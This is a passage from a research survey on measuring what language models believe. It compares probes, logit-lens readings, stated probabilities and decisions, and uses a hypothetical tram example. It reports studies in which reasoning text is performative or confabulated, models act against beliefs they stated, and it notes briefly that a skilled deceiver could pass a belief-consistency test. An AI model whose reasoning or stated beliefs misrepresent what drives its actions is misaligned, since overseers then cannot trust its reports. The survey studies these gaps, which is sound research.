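A probe learns to predict whatever labels the researcher gives it. Suppose the horse tram in Port Ansel closed in 1911, but a model is sure it closed in 1914. Probes trained on different labels could then give very different readings of the same activations.

| Training label | Used by | What the reading estimates | Reading in the horse tram example |
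|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own final answer | Boppana and colleagues | Where the model will end up | High for 1914 |
| Whether the final answer was right | Sarfati and colleagues | The chance that the model is right | Low, if the probe works well |
| The true answer | *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* | What the activations reveal about the truth | Could favor 1911 or neither |
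| The forced answer at the same point | Sosis, in one experiment | What the model would say if cut off there | Probably high for 1914 |

The first label comes closest to belief in the sense of what the model will conclude, but it has the same problem as continuations. The usual training losses are lowest when the probe outputs the true probability of each final answer given its input activations. If those activations contained everything relevant in the trace so far, a perfect probe would output the same probabilities as continuing the trace many times. Its readings would then obey the martingale property for any model, however biased. A real probe is imperfect, so its readings may have a slope, but the slope would reflect the probe's errors or information missing from its input.

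To get around this, Sosis trained probes on labels that record forced answers, which can break the rule. The early results were promising, but the probes had learned which letter the model preferred at each position in the trace, and the patterns largely disappeared when Sosis balanced the letters in the training data.

Probes trained on the true answer can fail even when the model has formed a view. In *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, the probes read one token position at a time in Gemma 3 27B, on 500 two-option questions. Their accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260, and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The author concludes that the model works out its answer very late. But Boppana and colleagues, who also got near-chance results with simple single-position probes, found the answer much earlier in the trace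 with probes that combined activations from all the tokens so far. A failed probe may therefore show only that the information was spread over many tokens.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, read activations without training a probe. They used the logit lens, which passes activations from inside the network directly through the model's final stage to get token probabilities. After every reasoning step, they recorded the probability of the *correct* answer's token and counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. Across nine open models and seven sets of questions, the two measures agreed on 61.9 percent of steps.

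Of 168,302 detected mismatches, 58.0 percent fell into a category called confabulated steps, in which the belief reading stayed almost constant while the text continued. Replacing the text in these steps with other text changed final accuracy by −0.002, well within chance (p = 0.78). This result is stronger evidence than the 58 percent figure that the model didn't need what it had written in those steps.

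Because the method tracks the correct answer, the 61.9 percent is harder to interpret as a measure of belief. If a model becomes certain of a wrong answer early and argues for it throughout, the correct answer's probability stays low and its text never appears, so the method records perfect agreement between belief and text. This may help explain why GPQA-Diamond, the hardest set, had scores between 0.70 and 0.81 for every model. Li, Yang and colleagues say they analyzed right and wrong answers separately to keep difficulty from distorting the score. The text search for the answer is also crude, since a model may mention the right option while considering all of them.

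On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the recall test, four of the models scored about 0.9 and the other five between 0.13 and 0.25. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models were in the high group, and the 14-billion-parameter one was in the low group. The timing of a model's decisions seems unlikely to vary this much within one family without following model size. A detail of the measurement, such as how each model writes its answer letter, seems a more likely cause. The average of 61.9 percent therefore shows that text and activations often differ on when an answer is settled, but it is a poor estimate of how often a judge would misread a particular model.

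## Checking reported beliefs against what the model does

When two reports of a model's belief disagree, researchers can check which one better predicts the model's choices. Suppose a café owner lets the Port Ansel model decide whether to lease the shop beside the tram stop, and tells it to sign if the line has at least a 45 percent chance of opening on time. The model will sign if it acts on a belief of 0.59, but not if it acts on a belief of 0.35.

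A model's stated beliefs can predict its choices without being accurate. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of play in a chess variant with hidden information, points out that a model can act just as its stated probabilities imply even when those probabilities are badly calibrated. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the confidence that models stated without reasoning helped predict when they would decline to answer, beyond what their token probabilities predicted, but it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

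### Inferring one belief from sixteen answers

One choice is weak evidence of what a model believes, because a model asked twice may choose differently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models sixteen questions about each case and tested whether a single hidden number could account for all the answers. The cases were 500 patients who might have chronic kidney disease, 500 players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and 500 social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. One question asked for a probability, two asked the model to pick one of five levels of likelihood, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

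The hidden number *z* lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder assume that the stated probability equals *z* on average, and that the chance of acting on decision *j* rises with *z*:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{act} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

They estimate α and β from one set of cases. For a new case, they infer *z* from some of the answers and predict the others. If α is 0.7 and β is 2 for the lease, a belief of 0.35 gives a 37 percent chance of signing, and a belief of 0.59 gives an 81 percent chance. One signature favors 0.59 over 0.35 by only about 2.2 to 1, but eight signatures in ten separate decisions favor it by about 50 to 1.

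For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could use a single hidden number, *z*, to predict decisions from answers to the probability questions, and the reverse. These predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and adding a second hidden number did not help.

Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from a model's single stated probability with predictions from all its other answers together, measuring how far each beat the chance score of 0.5. For the best models, the stated probability recovered more than 90 percent of the other answers' advantage over chance. For example, if the other answers together scored 0.90, recovering 90 percent of their advantage would give a score of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.86. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

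This result supports only reasoned reports. The prompts told the models to reason before giving either a probability or a decision, so the experiment included no quick reports. The score also depends only on how the reports rank the cases, so it would be the same if every report were 0.24 too low.

Comparing decision thresholds could detect such an error. Some prompts told the model to act above a stated probability, and Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of *z* at which each model began to act. If a model's reports were all 0.24 below the belief it acted on, a model told to act above 0.50 would begin to act at a report of 0.26. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, came closest to following its instructions. The weaker models began to act at different points depending on whether the prompt presented the same choice as a threshold, a pair of costs or a bet, and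 they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief is a property of the model or of a particular trace. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five traces for each of 30 cases per domain and gave five probabilities after each trace. Differences between traces accounted for about half of the variation in the reports on a case. In a second experiment, answers generally predicted other answers better when both followed the same trace. So if the Port Ansel model reports 0.9 after a trace about the finished track, that report should predict what the model does next in that conversation better than the average of 0.59 does.

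### Information that the report leaves out

A model's reported belief can predict its choices well and still omit information the model used. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test for such omissions by checking whether a model's action helps predict the truth once its reported probability is known.

Suppose a model reports a 0.30 probability of diabetes for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have the disease, and diagnoses 40 of the 100 with it. If the reported probability reflected all the information the model used in its diagnoses, about 30 percent of those 40 would have diabetes, the same rate as in the whole group. If instead 24 of the 40 have it, and only 6 of the other 60, the diagnoses reflect information that the reported probabilities left out.

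In symbols, the condition is that the action *a* and the true state θ are independent given the belief *p*:

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

If an agent weighs the outcomes of each action by its belief and then chooses with some randomness, the details of a case can affect its choice only by changing its belief. Among cases with the same belief, its choice is therefore unrelated to the truth. Yamin and colleagues prove this for any preferences that depend only on the action and the outcome. They also prove that if data meet this condition and choices shift systematically as the reported belief rises, the data could have come from a roughly rational agent that held the beliefs it reported.

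This does not prove that the model holds the reported beliefs. An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random satisfies the independence condition, and a sufficiently skilled deceiver could satisfy both conditions.

The experiments used four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. For 200 patient descriptions per task, each model stated a probability and, in a separate conversation, made or deferred a diagnosis. The models were GPT-5 at minimal and at high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all well behind today's best models. Both prompts called for short, fixed lines with no explanation. Llama therefore had little room to reason before either answer, while R1 and GPT-5 could reason in a trace before both. This means the results can't be due to pairing quick reports with reasoned actions.

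Every combination of model and task violated the condition, according to a statistical measure of the extra information in the action. To judge the size of the violations, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the diagnosis from the reported probability alone and another from both the probability and the action. Adding the action cut the squared error by an average of 15.2 percent for Llama, 5.1 percent for R1, 6.2 percent for GPT-5 at minimal effort, and 4.9 percent for GPT-5 at high effort. The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

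| Task | Extra information, GPT-5 minimal | Extra information, GPT-5 high | Error reduction, minimal | Error reduction, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.145 | 0.075 | 18.4% | 9.9% |
| Crying | 0.223 | 0.190 | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Fever | 0.145 | 0.094 | −0.1% | 1.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.019 | 0.046 | 0.0% | 0.9% |

More reasoning roughly halved the violation for heart disease on both measures. On the other tasks, the two measures disagree or the differences are small, so the results are weak evidence that reports made with more reasoning summarize decisions better.

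Random variation in the reports probably accounts for part of the violations. Suppose a model accurately believes that half of its patients each have a 0.30 chance of being ill and the rest a 0.50 chance, and it diagnoses everyone above 0.45. If each report is randomly 0.10 too high or too low, reports of 0.40 come equally from both halves. Among patients with that report, 50 percent of those diagnosed are ill, compared with 30 percent of those not diagnosed. The diagnosis therefore adds information about illness beyond the report, even though the model acted on its belief every time. The models' repeated reports on one patient had an average standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.11, close to the 0.10 in this example. Averaging several reports per patient would reduce the problem.

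Yamin and colleagues also ran a consistency test like Potash's, comparing each directly stated probability of disease with one calculated from the model's other answers. All the models typically showed larger mismatches than a statistical program trained on real patient data, and none was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so a poor consistency score is not good evidence that a model's reports fail to guide its actions.

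### Acting against a belief stated in the same answer

Three of the same researchers studied what happens when a model states its belief and its decision together. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used six small open models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters or so. They wrote 200 short case descriptions from 20 public datasets and attached different costs to the two possible mistakes. If acting needlessly costs *c*<sub>FP</sub> and failing to act costs *c*<sub>FN</sub>, the model should act when its belief is at least

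$$p^* = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

In one case, the penalty is 100 for giving a student unnecessary support and 1,000 for missing a dropout, so the model should offer support whenever its probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or about 0.091.

Before showing the model any costs, the researchers asked it for the probability five times and averaged the answers to get a reference belief. The model gave these reports in the same style as its later decisions, writing only a final answer in the direct condition and reasoning first in the chain-of-thought condition. This keeps the gap between quick and reasoned answers out of the comparison between beliefs and decisions.

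With direct answers, between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability in the same response, and larger models were barely more consistent. With step-by-step reasoning, the three most consistent models contradicted themselves in 5 to 8 percent of decisions, while the smaller models still did so in 15 to 50 percent, even with worked examples in some prompts. Eliciting the belief and the decision in the same mode doesn't guarantee that the decision follows from the belief.

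The stakes also changed the reported beliefs, although the evidence stayed the same. Sampling noise accounts for some of the change, because the later report is one sample and the reference is an average of five. If single reports have a standard deviation of 0.10, noise alone will make the two numbers differ by about 0.087 on average. After removing this effect, Yamin and colleagues found shifts of 0.16 to 0.24 with direct answers and 0.10 to 0.27 with reasoning. Mentioning the stakes can therefore change a small model's report by about as much as switching between direct and reasoned answers changes the tram forecast.

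The researchers reduced both faults by fine-tuning each model to repeat its own reference belief and choose the action that this belief implied. With direct answers, the shift in belief fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, and decisions became more consistent for every model. Consistency carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When training left out a whole class of presentations, such as bets and trading contracts, the models trained on direct answers still made inconsistent decisions in 16 to 43 percent of those cases. Three of the models trained with reasoning did worse on such cases than before training.

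None of this training made the quick and reasoned beliefs agree. Each model learned to preserve the belief it had already reported in its own style, so a model with a quick belief of 0.35 and a reasoned belief of 0.59 could learn to act consistently on each and still have a gap of 0.24 between them.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng et al., 2026) reports a similar conflict in agents that search a visual scene for a hidden answer. At each turn, the agent reasons, writes a line naming the answers it considers possible, and then either looks further or commits to an answer. When the evidence was insufficient and the line still named several possibilities, untrained agents committed anyway on 3 to 68 percent of turns. Training with rewards for well-timed actions cut this to 0.1 to 2.2 percent. The lines did not become consistently more exact, so the training mostly changed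 whether the agents acted on them.

### When asking reveals more than the decision used

A report can also be better informed than the behavior it should explain. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They asked the model about its surroundings but left the answers out of their main measure, because a separate question may draw out information that the model did not use when it chose its move. Similarly, asking the Port Ansel model for a probability might lead it to recall the date of the safety application, which it never considered when deciding about the lease.

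In one study, the model correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked in three decisions where the agent had walked into a wall. On 15 positions, its reports identified every neighboring wall correctly, while probes on the activations from the original decision were right 73 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the direction. The researchers caution that the reports' accuracy doesn't make them a more faithful record of the decision.

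The researchers also tracked both measures through the trace by forcing a move at many points and asking factual questions at some of them. In 682 places where the preferred move changed, the correctness of any of the six reported facts changed only 14 times. Still, adding the reports to a forecast of whether the agent was about to abandon a good move modestly improved the forecast.

Okcu and colleagues measured the belief-action gap by using probes to estimate where the model took itself to be and inferring from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap is the value lost by choosing the actual move instead of the best one under that estimated belief. It fell from 0.467 for moves forced before any reasoning to 0.268 for moves made after reasoning, although the probes' estimate of the position became less precise. The comparison is shaky because the researchers fitted the values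 separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. The fitted values predicted only 29 percent of the moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves.

### Preferences and matching modes

A model's actions depend on its preferences as well as its beliefs. If the Port Ansel model declines the lease, it might think the line will be late, or it might think an on-time opening is likely but dislike risking the café owner's money. Stating the payoffs helps only if the model adopts them, which weaker models do unreliably. Even the independence test assumes that preferences don't vary with the details of the case. If a model diagnosed older patients more readily at the same probability of illness, the test could count this caution as knowledge missing from the report.

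A model's choice can also depend on how the options are labeled. In the repeated two-player games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a model often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labeled "B". Writing the model's belief into the prompt made the choices more balanced. Researchers should therefore swap the labels, and ask for the belief and the action in separate conversations so that the stated belief can't influence the choice.

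Whether the model decides quickly or after reasoning is harder to deal with. Suppose the Port Ansel model follows the café owner's 45 percent rule exactly, using whatever probability it would report at that moment.

| How the model decides | How often it signs | Prediction from the snap report, 0.35 | Prediction from the average reasoned report, 0.59 | Prediction from a report after the same trace |
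|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Never | Never | Always | No trace |
| After reasoning | In half of the traces | Never | Always | Right every time |

If a researcher makes the model decide at once, its quick report predicts the decision perfectly and seems to be the true belief. If she lets the model reason first, a report made after the same reasoning trace predicts the decision perfectly. Each report predicts best when the decision comes from the same process, so agreement between a report and a decision doesn't show that the report is the model's one underlying belief. The same applies to the laboratory study in which judge-read beliefs agreed with beliefs inferred from the model's choice of experiments, since the judge had read the trace that led to each choice.

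A fairer test would collect snap reports, reasoned reports, immediate decisions and reasoned decisions on the same cases. None of these studies did. Pal and colleagues' betting experiment came closest, but only the betting prompt showed the market price. With all four measurements, researchers could check whether snap reports help predict reasoned decisions beyond what reasoned reports predict. If they do, snap reports contain information about the model's belief that still applies when the model reasons before deciding.
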